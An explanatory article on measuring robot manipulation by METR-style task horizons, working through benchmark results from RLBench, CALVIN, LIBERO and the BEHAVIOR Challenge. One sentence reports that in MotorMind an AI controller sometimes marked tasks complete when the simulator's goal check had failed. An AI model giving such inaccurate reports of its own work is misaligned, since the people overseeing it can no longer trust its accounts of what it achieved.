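# How long a physical task can robots complete? Task horizons in robotic manipulation

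## What does a task horizon mean for a robot?

A task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a machine completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A machine with a 50% task horizon of ten minutes completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, most of those that take one minute, and few of those that take several hours. The measure comes from research on software agents, which are language models that write code and run commands until they finish a job.

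Robotic manipulation means changing the state of objects through physical contact, as in picking, placing, folding, opening, cooking and cleaning. Moving through a space is a separate skill, though many household jobs need both. Researchers usually report a success rate, which the survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) defines as the proportion of attempts that complete the task. Success rates are hard to compare across tasks. If one robot stacks cups 90% of the time and another loads a dishwasher 40% of the time, the percentages don't show which robot is more capable, because they don't account for how much more work it is to load a dishwasher. The time a human needs for each task might provide a common scale, though applying it to a robot with grippers instead of hands raises other problems.

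### How to read a horizon off a curve

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks in software and machine learning research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and for each task the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating. They then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve for each model:

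$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h* the logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). For an invented robot with a horizon of four minutes it gives:

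| Human time for the task | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 94% |
| 2 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 4 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 33% | 20% |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 6% |

In practice, researchers estimate *h* from success rates. Suppose a robot succeeds at 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of sixteen-minute tasks. The log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are +1.39 and −1.39. In the model, log-odds fall linearly with the logarithm of time, so they reach zero halfway between ln 1 and ln 16, which makes *h* four minutes. They fall by 2.77 while the logarithm of time rises by ln 16, also 2.77, so *β* is 1. Logistic regression estimates *h* and *β* from all the tasks at once.

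The slope *β* determines how much the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h/4^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1 and half of it when *β* is 2. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1. This slope is gentle, meaning that software agents fail at a fair share of short tasks and complete some very long ones. The curve shouldn't be trusted as far out as 99%, where a *β* of 1 would make the horizon 99 times shorter than at 50%. A note by METR (2026) on the limits of the method says that measuring a 99% horizon would require roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far less than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. A household robot that drops one plate in a hundred would probably still annoy its owner,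 so the difficulty of measuring 99% horizons limits how well horizons can show whether robots are ready for homes.

Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes for the model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

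A task horizon also depends on whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on METR's own code fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI results matched the contractors' times. The choice of person matters less for housework, since almost any adult can clear a table, and a professional might be twice as fast but hardly 18 times. For robots, the harder question is whether to time a person using their own body or controlling the robot's.

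### Policies, simulators and what counts as success

A robot's policy is the program that controls it, usually a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Most policies in this field learn by imitation. A person controls the robot remotely through a task (teleoperation), and the network learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network that already links images and text, and takes an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" along with the camera view. A world action model starts from video prediction, and predicts the coming images and the movements together. In LLM agent control, a general language model controls the robot by calling tools, writing code or choosing among ready-made skills.

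Much of the testing happens in a simulator, software that computes how a virtual robot and virtual objects move and touch. Simulated trials are easy to run and repeat, and the program tracks every object's position, so it can check automatically whether the goal was met. This check is needed because a policy's own report of success is unreliable. *MotorMind* (2026), which used a general vision-language model to control a simulated arm, has a failure category for episodes in which the model marked the task complete while the simulator's goal test was false. On a real robot, a person usually has to judge the result and reset the scene, and every trial takes minutes.

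Benchmarks can also define success differently. *ManipScope* (2026) records a success when the goal conditions hold at any point during execution, while *RoboTeam* (2026), which tests many robot arms controlled by AI agents, checks the final state. A robot that sets a cup upright and then knocks it over could pass under *ManipScope* and fail under *RoboTeam*. *RoboTeam* also lets agents retry, so a robot may drop many objects and still complete the task, and it counts those failures separately. This is close to METR's convention, which judges whether the agent completed the task without help. The robotic equivalent of help is an intervention during a run, which can be a reset, a correction or a period of remote control by a person.

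Full-task success is the share of attempts in which the robot meets every goal. Many robotics papers report partial credit as well, because full success on long tasks is often near zero and a column of zeros can't rank anything. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that strings instructions together, uses the average sequence length, which *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* writes as

$$\text{Avg. Len} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i$$

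where *M* is the number of attempts and *L* is the number of subtasks the robot completes in order before its first error. Take four attempts at a five-step chain that end after 5, 5, 3 and 1 steps. The average is 3.5 and the full-task success rate is 50%. Another robot that stops after 4, 4, 3 and 3 steps also averages 3.5, and it has never finished the job. Only the full-task rate can go into the horizon formula as METR uses it.

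Averages over a whole benchmark also hide differences in success between tasks. *ManipScope* distinguishes pooled success, the fraction of all attempts that succeed, from an overall score that weights its six families of tasks equally. If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at easy picks and 1 of 10 attempts at a hard task, the pooled rate is 83% and the equal-weight rate is 50%. Estimating a horizon instead requires each task's success rate and the time a human takes to do it. Robotics papers often report the success rates but not the human times.

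### Four clocks

A person's time is the only one METR's formula needs. A robot experiment can produce four different times, and it is easy to take one for another:

- bare-handed time, which a skilled person needs with their own hands and ordinary tools;
- teleoperation time, which a person needs to do the job by driving the robot;
- the robot's own time, which the policy takes when it works alone;
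- the length of an unattended run, over which the robot keeps going without human help, often repeating one job.

Clearing a table is a convenient example because *RoboPaint* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured part of it. Trained operators collected demonstrations both by hand, in gloves fitted with sensors, and by teleoperation. This took about two and a half hours by hand and about twelve hours by teleoperation, or 4.8 times as long. The paper's wording suggests 100 demonstrations per task, which would mean about 1.5 minutes per table by hand and 7.2 minutes by teleoperation. The other two entries below are illustrative and assume a robot slightly slower than the teleoperated demonstrations it was trained on.

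| Clock | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-handed | 1.5 minutes | Derived from Fan and colleagues, hands in sensor gloves |
| Teleoperation | 7.2 minutes | Derived from Fan and colleagues |
| Robot's own time | 8 minutes | Illustrative |
| Unattended run | 8 hours, 60 tables | Illustrative |

If this robot clears half of its tables properly, the evidence points to a 50% horizon of around 1.5 minutes for this sort of work, though one task isn't enough to fit a horizon. Using the length of the demonstration would give 7.2 minutes, and using the length of the shift would give eight hours, which is 320 times too long. METR explicitly rules out counting repeated work this way for software, because a thousand one-hour problems in a row are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

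There is still a decent argument for using teleoperation time. METR generally gives its human experts the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and the equivalent for a robot is a person teleoperating it. Teleoperation time also separates the policy's shortcomings from the hardware's, because a human operator will also fail to pick up a coin if the gripper can't do it.

But the length of a demonstration depends heavily on how the person controls the robot. In *DexDirect* (2026), people who guided the robot arm directly finished the same tasks 1.8 to 4.8 times faster than people using a rival interface called TeleDex. A lab could therefore change a robot's measured horizon by a similar factor by buying better controllers, without changing the policy. METR also describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, and people do the work a household robot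 would replace with their bare hands. So "human time" here means bare-handed time, and demonstration length is a stand-in that needs correcting.

How large should the correction be? Most of the authors of the table-clearing comparison work at Paxini Tech, whose robot hand the study uses, and the study promotes a substitute for teleoperation. They had some reason to be content with a slow result. Other groups with other tasks land in the same region, though:

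- *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) timed movements for eye surgery at a median of 37.2 seconds by hand and 111.0 seconds by teleoperation, a factor of three, on the fourth trial. The gap was still narrowing with practice.
- Two users in *HAND Me the Data* (2025) recorded demonstrations over three times faster by hand than with a virtual-reality controller.
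- In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), a handheld gripper reached 48% of the speed of a bare hand at arranging cups and was more than three times faster than teleoperation, so the hand was more than six times faster. These rates include resetting the scene, which is easier for someone standing next to it.
- Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DexViTac*, report 13.1 seconds by hand and 112.3 seconds by teleoperation, nearly a factor of nine. Their own hourly rate of 84 teleoperated demonstrations implies about 43 seconds each, which would bring the factor down to about three.

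A factor of three to six seems a reasonable working range, though some tasks fall far outside it. On a tossing task in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, the teleoperator did not succeed once in fifteen minutes, so no ratio can be computed.

The factor also seems to grow with the task, which is a bigger problem. Fan and colleagues measured 2.57 for picking and placing, 4.8 for clearing a table and 5.33 for folding clothes. Folding took about five times as long as picking and placing when done by hand, and nearly eleven times as long when done by teleoperation. A constant factor would be harmless because it multiplies *h* without changing *β*, but a growing one stretches the long end of the scale and makes the curve look flatter than it is. It would also make progress look faster, because each step towards longer tasks would count for more minutes than it should. Six tasks from one company's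 lab can't establish the pattern, but it is what one would expect for jobs that need two hands and a light touch.

A robot tends to work at the speed of the demonstrations it was trained on. *ALOHA Lightning* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that remote control adds delay and prevents operators from feeling what the robot touches, so they move slowly and carefully, and the policy copies their pace. For that study, people instead held the robot's arms and moved them through the task. On a small version of table clearing, moving a cup, bowl, spoon and plate from a pan into a tray, the resulting policy took 6.81 seconds. A policy trained on demonstrations by puppeteering, in which the operator moves one pair of arms and the robot's arms follow, took 16.05 seconds. The human time for the job was the same in both cases, so the faster robot's speed does not lengthen its task horizon.

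Speed matters when a task has a deadline. A simulator can pause its physics while the network computes its next move, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. *RoboClock* (Zhao, 2026) keeps the environment's clock running during that computation, on 60 tasks where timing matters. The best of more than 30 methods, a VLA called π0.5, met the requirements in 8.3% of attempts at the easy level. Without a deadline, extra minutes may not help much. The controller in *MotorMind* succeeded 66.7% of the time with a budget of either 300 or 450 seconds, 50% with 900 seconds, and 60% with an hour. *RoboTeam* allows 24 hours for a puzzle, but a team of arms that needs most of that time has not done a 24-hour task.

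Throughput is the natural measure for unattended runs. *SuperSuit* (2026) computes it as successful autonomous completions per hour, including time lost to timeouts, safety stops and resets. An employer would care more about this rate than about the task horizon, which describes how long a job the robot can take on.

### Is time the right unit?

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its January 2026 note puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software and research work. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how long a task a robot can do from a language model's horizon of some hours on software tasks.

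The same note gives a "real-world coffee-making time horizon" of about two minutes for the model Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but no robot took part. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, the LessWrong user philh walked around his flat, sending photographs to the model and following its instructions. A commenter counted three mistakes that needed human intervention, in a job that would take an experienced person about seven minutes. Assuming that mistakes occur at a constant rate, the commenter calculated a 50% horizon of 1.6 minutes, with an interval from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. Later commenters reported that some newer models managed nearly without error and others failed badly. Because a person did all the gripping and pouring, the figure reflects the model's vision and planning, and a robot would also need to handle the objects itself.

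A deeper objection is that difficulty may have no common unit. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, notes that Claude Shannon needed about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether that makes Amundsen's feat three fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard in computation, in muscle, in persuasion or in insight, and the essay questions whether hours can measure them all on one scale. Some commenters grant much of this but defend the measure because human time predicts in practice what models can do, whatever the theory behind it. Evidence from METR's software tasks supports this defence. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success, although models also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length.

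The objection is stronger for robots. METR researcher David Rein told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the method deliberately factors out expertise by timing only people who already have it. He tentatively suggested that it then measures something like the number of actions a task requires. In manipulation, the method factors out the human hand and the years of childhood practice behind it, which robots lack. People can fish a key out of a pocket in two seconds, for example, because they are very good at it.

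Experiments by Yao and colleagues provide a small test of this. Their demonstrators had to insert a battery into a remote control in under seven seconds and clear the little table in six, so the two tasks take people nearly the same time. Policies trained on puppeteered demonstrations cleared the table in 90% of trials and inserted the battery in 55%. The rates are multiples of five points, which suggests only about twenty trials per task, and the times are for people moving robot arms rather than using their hands directly. Still, the difference in length is too small to explain such a wide gap in success. With the better training method, the rates rose to 100% and 85%.

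We can still fit a curve to robot data, but the result will depend a good deal on how many of the tasks involve batteries and how many involve plates, and robotics has no agreed suite that fixes this mix. METR's tasks run from about a second to about 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, so differences between kinds of task partly average out. In a suite whose tasks all take between five seconds and a minute, those differences could easily outweigh the effect of length. The mix matters even in software. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

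## What do the short simulation benchmarks show?

Since 2019, robotics researchers have compared policies on a few shared sets of simulated tasks. Three influential sets are RLBench, CALVIN and LIBERO. In each, one robot arm works at a table or counter, and most of the tasks would take a person a few seconds.

### Tasks and scores

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) has 100 hand-designed tasks, ranging from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it. In one of the simpler tasks, the robot takes the lid off a saucepan. It succeeds if a virtual sensor detects the lid while the gripper is holding it, and it gets no partial credit. Researchers usually report results on 18 of the tasks, a subset that comes from work on a policy called PerAct. *HDFlow* still used this subset in May 2026, with 100 successful demonstrations per task.

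A motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm, generated those demonstrations by steering the arm through waypoints that the task's designer had placed. Dividing the number of steps by the control frequency would therefore give the planner's time, not a person's. The policies on the RLBench leaderboard also predict only the next key pose of the gripper and leave the path between poses to a planner, so a policy may make only a handful of decisions in a whole task. RLBench scores are useful for comparing policies, but they can't be converted into a horizon until someone times people on the tasks.

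*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has longer sequences. It simulates a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and three coloured blocks, and combines 34 subtasks into 1,000 chains of five. In one chain, the robot has to open the drawer, push a block into it, take the block out, stack it on another and close the drawer. The simulator checks each step against a physical threshold, such as a drawer moving at least 10 cm or a lifted block rising at least 5 cm from the table. The robot receives the next instruction only after the simulator confirms the previous step, so it never has to plan the order or remember the list.

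CALVIN's training data is 24 hours of free play by people wearing virtual-reality headsets. The researchers cut it into windows that they describe as one to two seconds long, although their baseline policy trained on windows of 16 to 32 steps, which last 0.5 to 1.1 seconds at the robot's rate of 30 commands a second. The windows weren't cut to fit whole subtasks, so they are only a rough guide to how long a subtask takes. If each subtask takes one to two seconds, a chain of five takes 5 to 10 seconds, and probably somewhat more because the arm has to travel between objects.

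In the hardest setting, the policy trains on three versions of the desk and is tested on a fourth, with different textures and with the door, drawer and buttons in new places. The first baseline never finished a chain there. Even when it trained and was tested on the same desk, its best rate was 0.08%, less than one chain in a thousand. Later results usually appear as an average sequence length. With *L* again standing for the steps completed before the first failure, it can also be written as

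$$\text{Avg. Len} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(L \ge k)$$

which is the sum of the shares of chains that reach at least one step, at least two, and so on. A policy called RoboFlamingo reached these five points in 82.4%, 61.9%, 46.6%, 33.1% and 23.5% of chains, which add up to 2.48. RoboFlamingo is also where VLAs enter CALVIN's history: *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes it as a fine-tuned vision-language model with 3 billion parameters.

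LIBERO is the most widely used of the three. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 generated tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by teleoperation with a desktop controller. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites each have ten short tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the Long suite has ten longer ones. In one long task, listed in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right one. A task's goal is a list of conditions, such as "the drawer is open" or "the mug is on the plate", and the simulation ends as soon as all of them hold.

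Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a policy learns tasks one after another and may forget the earlier ones. Their first results on Long are therefore averages over checkpoints during training (0.48 for one of the better network designs). Most researchers now train on all the tasks together and report plain success rates, so later scores can't be compared with those first results.

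The survey *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* collected results for all three suites up to mid-2025:

| Suite and measure | Early result | A VLA | Highest in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, 18 tasks, success rate | 49.4% (PerAct, 2023) | 88.2% (BridgeVLA, 2025) | 89.4% (EquAct, 2025) |
| CALVIN, new desk, average length out of 5 | 0.31 (the 2021 baseline) | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo, 2023) | 4.28 (SeeR-Large) |
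| LIBERO-Long, success rate | 50.5% (Diffusion Policy, 2023) | 53.7% (OpenVLA, 2024) | 92.0% (UniVLA, 2025) |

VLAs explain only part of the rise. On LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA barely beat Diffusion Policy, which had no pretraining on robot data. A later fine-tuning recipe raised OpenVLA's score to 91.1%, so the training method mattered more than starting from a vision-language model. EquAct, which scored highest on RLBench, isn't a VLA. Its network is built so that if the scene is rotated, the robot's movement rotates to match.

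Scores have continued to rise since the survey. *LatBot* (November 2025), a VLA, averaged 98.0% over LIBERO's four suites, with 500 attempts on each. But researchers still use the Long suite, which is the focus of the LIBERO results in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (October 2026).

### A horizon from an average score

LIBERO has human demonstrations, so it allows a rough horizon estimate. According to *Libra-VLA* (2026), the training data for the four suites contains 1,693 demonstrations and 273,465 frames, recorded at 10 frames a second. That is 161.5 frames, or about 16 seconds, per demonstration. Solving the horizon formula for *h* gives

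$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *t* is now the average demonstration length and *p* the average success rate. OpenVLA averaged 76.5% over the four suites, which is odds of 3.26 to 1. With a *β* of 1, the horizon is 16 × 3.26, or about 53 seconds. With a *β* of 2, the odds enter as a square root and the horizon is 29 seconds.

Treating four suites as a single task is crude, but the separate scores allow a check. A task like the one with the mugs is two short tasks joined together, so a Long demonstration might take twice as long as one from the other suites. If it does, and each suite supplies about a quarter of the data, the short demonstrations average 13 seconds and the Long ones 26. OpenVLA succeeded at 84.1% of the short tasks and 53.7% of the Long ones. A curve through these two points has a *β* of about 2.2 and a horizon of 28 seconds, close to the lower of the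 two estimates above.

These times are all for teleoperation. If people are three to six times faster with their bare hands, 29 to 53 seconds becomes about 5 to 18 seconds. The frame rate is also uncertain. LIBERO runs on simulation software called Robosuite, which defaults to 20 control steps a second. If people recorded the demonstrations at that rate, every figure here should be halved.

The estimate could hardly have come out very differently. At a *β* of 1, any success rate between 20% and 80% puts the horizon within a factor of four of the task length. For tasks of 16 seconds, that means between 4 seconds and about a minute. Horizons outside this range come from very high or very low scores, where the result depends mostly on the assumed slope:

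| Policy | Average over four suites | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 76.5% | 53 seconds | 29 seconds |
| UniVLA (2025) | 95.2% | 5.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| LatBot (2025) | 98.0% | 13 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

I would not rely on the last two rows. The success rate rises by less than three points from UniVLA to LatBot, but at a *β* of 1 the horizon more than doubles. The few remaining failures may have little to do with task length and might come from one awkward object or a faulty goal check. No task in the suite is long enough to test a horizon of several minutes.

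A nearly solved suite can therefore give only a lower bound on a policy's horizon. UniVLA's 92.0% success rate on Long suggests that its 50% horizon on these tasks exceeds 26 seconds of demonstration, or roughly 4 to 9 seconds for a person using bare hands. Researchers need longer tasks, such as the household chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, to find the task length at which such a policy fails half the time.

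CALVIN needs no assumption about *β*, because it reports success at five chain lengths. RoboFlamingo's success rate falls from 61.9% at two steps to 46.6% at three, so it crosses 50% a little before the third step. At one to two seconds per step, that is a horizon of about 3 to 6 seconds. The policy from *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* finished all five steps in 50.0% of chains, which puts its horizon at 5 to 10 seconds. SeeR-Large finished 74.0%, so its horizon is longer than CALVIN can measure. LIBERO has the same limit, though scores there are higher.

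### When objects, positions or instructions change

These horizons apply to tasks the policies trained on. As researchers now use it, LIBERO tests a policy on its training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by shifts that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call visually imperceptible in *LIBERO-PRO*. They built a version with larger changes and used it to test OpenVLA and two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5.

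All three policies score above 90% on the standard test in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. When the researchers moved the objects or modified the task, success fell to nearly zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which completed 38% of the Goal tasks with the objects in new positions, while OpenVLA and π0 completed none. Changing an object's colour or size, or the wording of the instruction, reduced success less. The researchers don't see this as a good sign, because they suspect the policies were already making little use of the object or the wording.

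Some of their examples support that suspicion. When the researchers put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood, a policy told to put the dressing in the basket grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the policy closed its gripper on empty air at the usual spot. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" or random letters barely changed the movement.

In the example most relevant to task length, the policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given one instruction to do both in order. If difficulty depended only on length, the combined task should have been only somewhat harder than its parts. This is a single pair of tasks, but it suggests that a policy can score well on a 26-second task without being able to combine skills it already has to complete another one.

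These conditions change the horizon estimate a great deal. If Goal tasks take 13 seconds to demonstrate, a 38% success rate gives π0.5 a horizon of 8 to 10 seconds, or roughly 1.5 to 3.5 seconds when measured by how long a person would take with bare hands. For OpenVLA and π0, a success rate of zero gives only an upper bound, somewhere below the length of the shortest tasks in the suite. These two policies fail because the bowl has moved, and they might fail just as reliably on a shorter task with a moved bowl, so the bound is not good evidence that they can manage only very short tasks.

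Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units, and for π0.5 at around 0.4. If these units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, 20 cm is too large a shift on a small table to call minor, though a person would not find the task any harder. A robot that repeats one job at a fixed workstation may never face such a shift, so for that use the original LIBERO score is more informative than the new one. Such shifts are common in housework, since people rarely leave a mug in the same place twice.

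Results on the other suites are more mixed. COLOSSEUM, an extension of RLBench, varies lighting, textures, object sizes, distracting objects and camera positions. The survey reports an average loss of 4.3% for one policy, SAM2Act, and 17.3% for PerAct. These losses are much smaller than the collapse on LIBERO-PRO, perhaps because most of the changes affect how the scene looks and not the task itself. CALVIN's hardest setting already puts the fixtures in unfamiliar places and uses instructions with new wording. The first baseline completed the opening step of a chain 48.9% of the time on a familiar desk but only 20.2% on a new one. The later scores of around four steps out of five come from this setting, so I trust them more than LIBERO's, even though the objects are plain blocks and every part of the desk appears somewhere in the training data.

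Researchers have started to report results on LIBERO-PRO alongside the original LIBERO. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses 200 attempts for each combination of suite and type of change, then averages over four types: object, position, wording and task. The separate figures are more useful than that average, because no single horizon describes a policy that nearly always succeeds under some conditions and always fails under others. For example, a hypothetical policy that scores 95% on object and wording changes and zero on position and task changes would average 47.5%, and the formula would give it a horizon close to the length of the tasks.

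Simulation can still be a good test. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested policies in them without any training on the benchmark. For picking up objects, the policies' simulated scores correlated at 0.96 with their results in 752 trials on real robots. This is good evidence that a simulator can rank policies correctly, although the simulated and real scores may still differ. Wording also affected the results. π0 came within 1% of π0.5 with verbs that were common in the training data, but the gap was 14% with rarer ones.

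### When the attempt stops

A score also depends on whether success counts at any point or only at the end. Kim and colleagues tested the policies π0, π0.5 and a variant called π0-FAST under both rules. Oracle termination stops the robot at the first success, while a fixed horizon runs all 300 steps before the simulator checks the result. The scores differed because the policies sometimes reached the goal and then undid it.

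The difference is easy to write down. Let *G*(*s*) be 1 when the scene *s* meets the goal, and let *H* be the step limit. The two scores are

$$P\big(\exists\, t \le H : G(s_t)=1\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(G(s_H)=1\big)$$

The first score is never lower than the second. Raising the step limit can't lower the first score, because extra steps only add chances to succeed. It can raise or lower the second, because the robot has more time both to recover from mistakes and to undo a success.

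The time limit matters a good deal because the robots retry. In successful attempts at picking up an object, π0 switched between grasping and letting go an average of 4.63 times, and π0.5 switched 2.65 times. The medians were 3 and 1, so a minority of attempts with many retries pulled the averages up. Many of those attempts would count as failures under a tight limit. With a generous limit and oracle termination, they count as successes, even if the robot would have dropped the object a moment later.

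LIBERO and RLBench end an attempt at the first success, while CALVIN moves on to the next instruction. So for almost every score in this section, something outside the policy detects when the task is done. I think this should count as help when measuring a horizon in METR's sense, because a person who clears a table also notices that it is clear and stops. In Kim and colleagues' navigation task, a policy has to signal that it has arrived and fails if it signals wrongly, but their manipulation tasks have no such rule.

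The effect on a horizon could be substantial. Suppose a policy reaches the goal in 80% of attempts but undoes its work in a quarter of those, so 60% of attempts end with the goal met. At a *β* of 1, its horizon is four times the task length if reaching the goal at any point counts as success, and one and a half times if the goal must still be met at the end.

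## How long a household task can robots finish in simulation?

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition that the Stanford Vision and Learning Lab has run since 2025, has longer tasks than LIBERO. A simulated robot has to do whole chores in simulated homes, such as loading a car or clearing food from a table into the fridge. A teleoperator takes about six minutes for the average chore. The winning system completed 12.4% of its attempts in 2025 and 48.2% in 2026. The 2026 rate is almost 50%, but it is still difficult to derive a 50% horizon from it, because robots finish some chores far more often than others of the same length.

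### Homes, robot and scoring

The tasks come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 household activities that run in a simulator called OmniGibson. OmniGibson simulates doors, cloth and liquids as well as solid objects, and tracks whether an onion is sliced or a lamp is on, for example. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) used 50 of these activities. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) kept them, added 50 more and increased the number of homes from three to seven. According to the challenge's *call for participation*, the robot may have to go from the kitchen to the living room, remember where it left an item, and return to a cupboard.

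The robot is a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro. It has a wheeled base that can move in any direction, a torso with four joints, and two arms, each with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, and it senses the positions of its joints.

Each task has a list of goal conditions that the simulator can check. Where a goal can be met in several ways, there is one list for each. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) ranks systems by Q-score, which gives partial credit for the list that the final scene matches best:

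$$Q = \max_{c}\ \frac{\text{number of conditions in list } c \text{ that hold}}{\text{number of conditions in list } c}$$

An attempt that meets every condition scores 1 and counts as a full success. Scores for turning on a radio are always 0 or 1, so that task seems to have a single condition. Scores for putting away Halloween decorations come in sevenths, which implies seven conditions. As in LIBERO, the simulator ends the attempt as soon as the robot meets the whole goal.

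The organisers provide 200 demonstrations of each task, which people recorded with a teleoperation system called JoyLo. The demonstrations average 397 seconds for the 50 tasks of 2025 and 352 seconds for the 100 tasks of 2026. The 2026 set includes the 2025 tasks, so demonstrations of the 50 new tasks must average about 306 seconds.

These times also set the deadline, which in 2025 was twice the mean demonstration time, or about 13 minutes for an average task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* reduced this to 1.5 times in 2026, or just under nine minutes. The limit counts simulated time, so slow computation doesn't use it up.

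Every test task appears 200 times in the training data, and only the layout of the scene is new. Some layouts differ considerably from those in training. In the bacon-cooking task, seven of the ten public test scenes had the tray on a fridge shelf about 41 cm lower than in any training demonstration. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, think this helps explain why their learned policy scored zero on the task, though it also failed in the other three scenes.

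### Official and self-reported results

Teams can test their systems on ten public scenes per task as often as they like. The organisers then run the leading entries on private scenes, ten per task in 2025 and twenty in 2026. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, the report of the 2026 runner-up, reproduce the official top six for that year. The leading private-test results are:

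| Year and rank | Team | Approach | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st | Robot Learning Collective | VLA | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, 2nd | Comet | VLA | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2026, 1st | The North Star | "Hierarchical Phys. RSI" | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, 2nd | IF1001 | World action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, 3rd | Cyber | World action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026, 4th | Anyverse | VLA with a language-model coordinator | 0.498 | 32.0% |

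The top two teams in 2025 fully succeeded in 62 (12.4%) and 57 (11.4%) of their 500 private attempts each. On the public scenes, Comet had the higher rate of full success, 14.4% against 11.2%, so it's unclear from these results which system finishes chores more often.

The North Star competed as a Huawei team in 2025 and finished fourth with a score of 0.120. RSI in its 2026 method stands for recursive self-improvement, the general term for a system that helps improve itself. We can't tell from that label which parts of the system improved or how much of the work people did.

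The new tasks are slightly easier than the old ones, but they can't explain the rise since 2025. In its own tests, the runner-up succeeded in 38.1% of attempts on the original 50 tasks, three times the 2025 winner's rate, even though it had less time. It succeeded in 43.8% of attempts on the 50 new tasks.

Q-scores are much higher than success rates because robots often finish most of a chore. In the runner-up's tests, the average Q-score for sorting vegetables was 0.71, but the robot completed the task only once in 30 attempts. The horizon estimates below therefore use only full-task success.

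Scores that teams report from the public scenes need more caution than the official ones. The runner-up scored about the same on both, with 40.9% on the public scenes and 41.2% on the private ones. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) had 45.4% full success and a Q-score of 0.641 on the public scenes, but the official entry under the same method name scored only 32.0% and 0.498. The team may have improved the system after submitting it. It may also have tuned the system on the public scenes, which would inflate the public scores.

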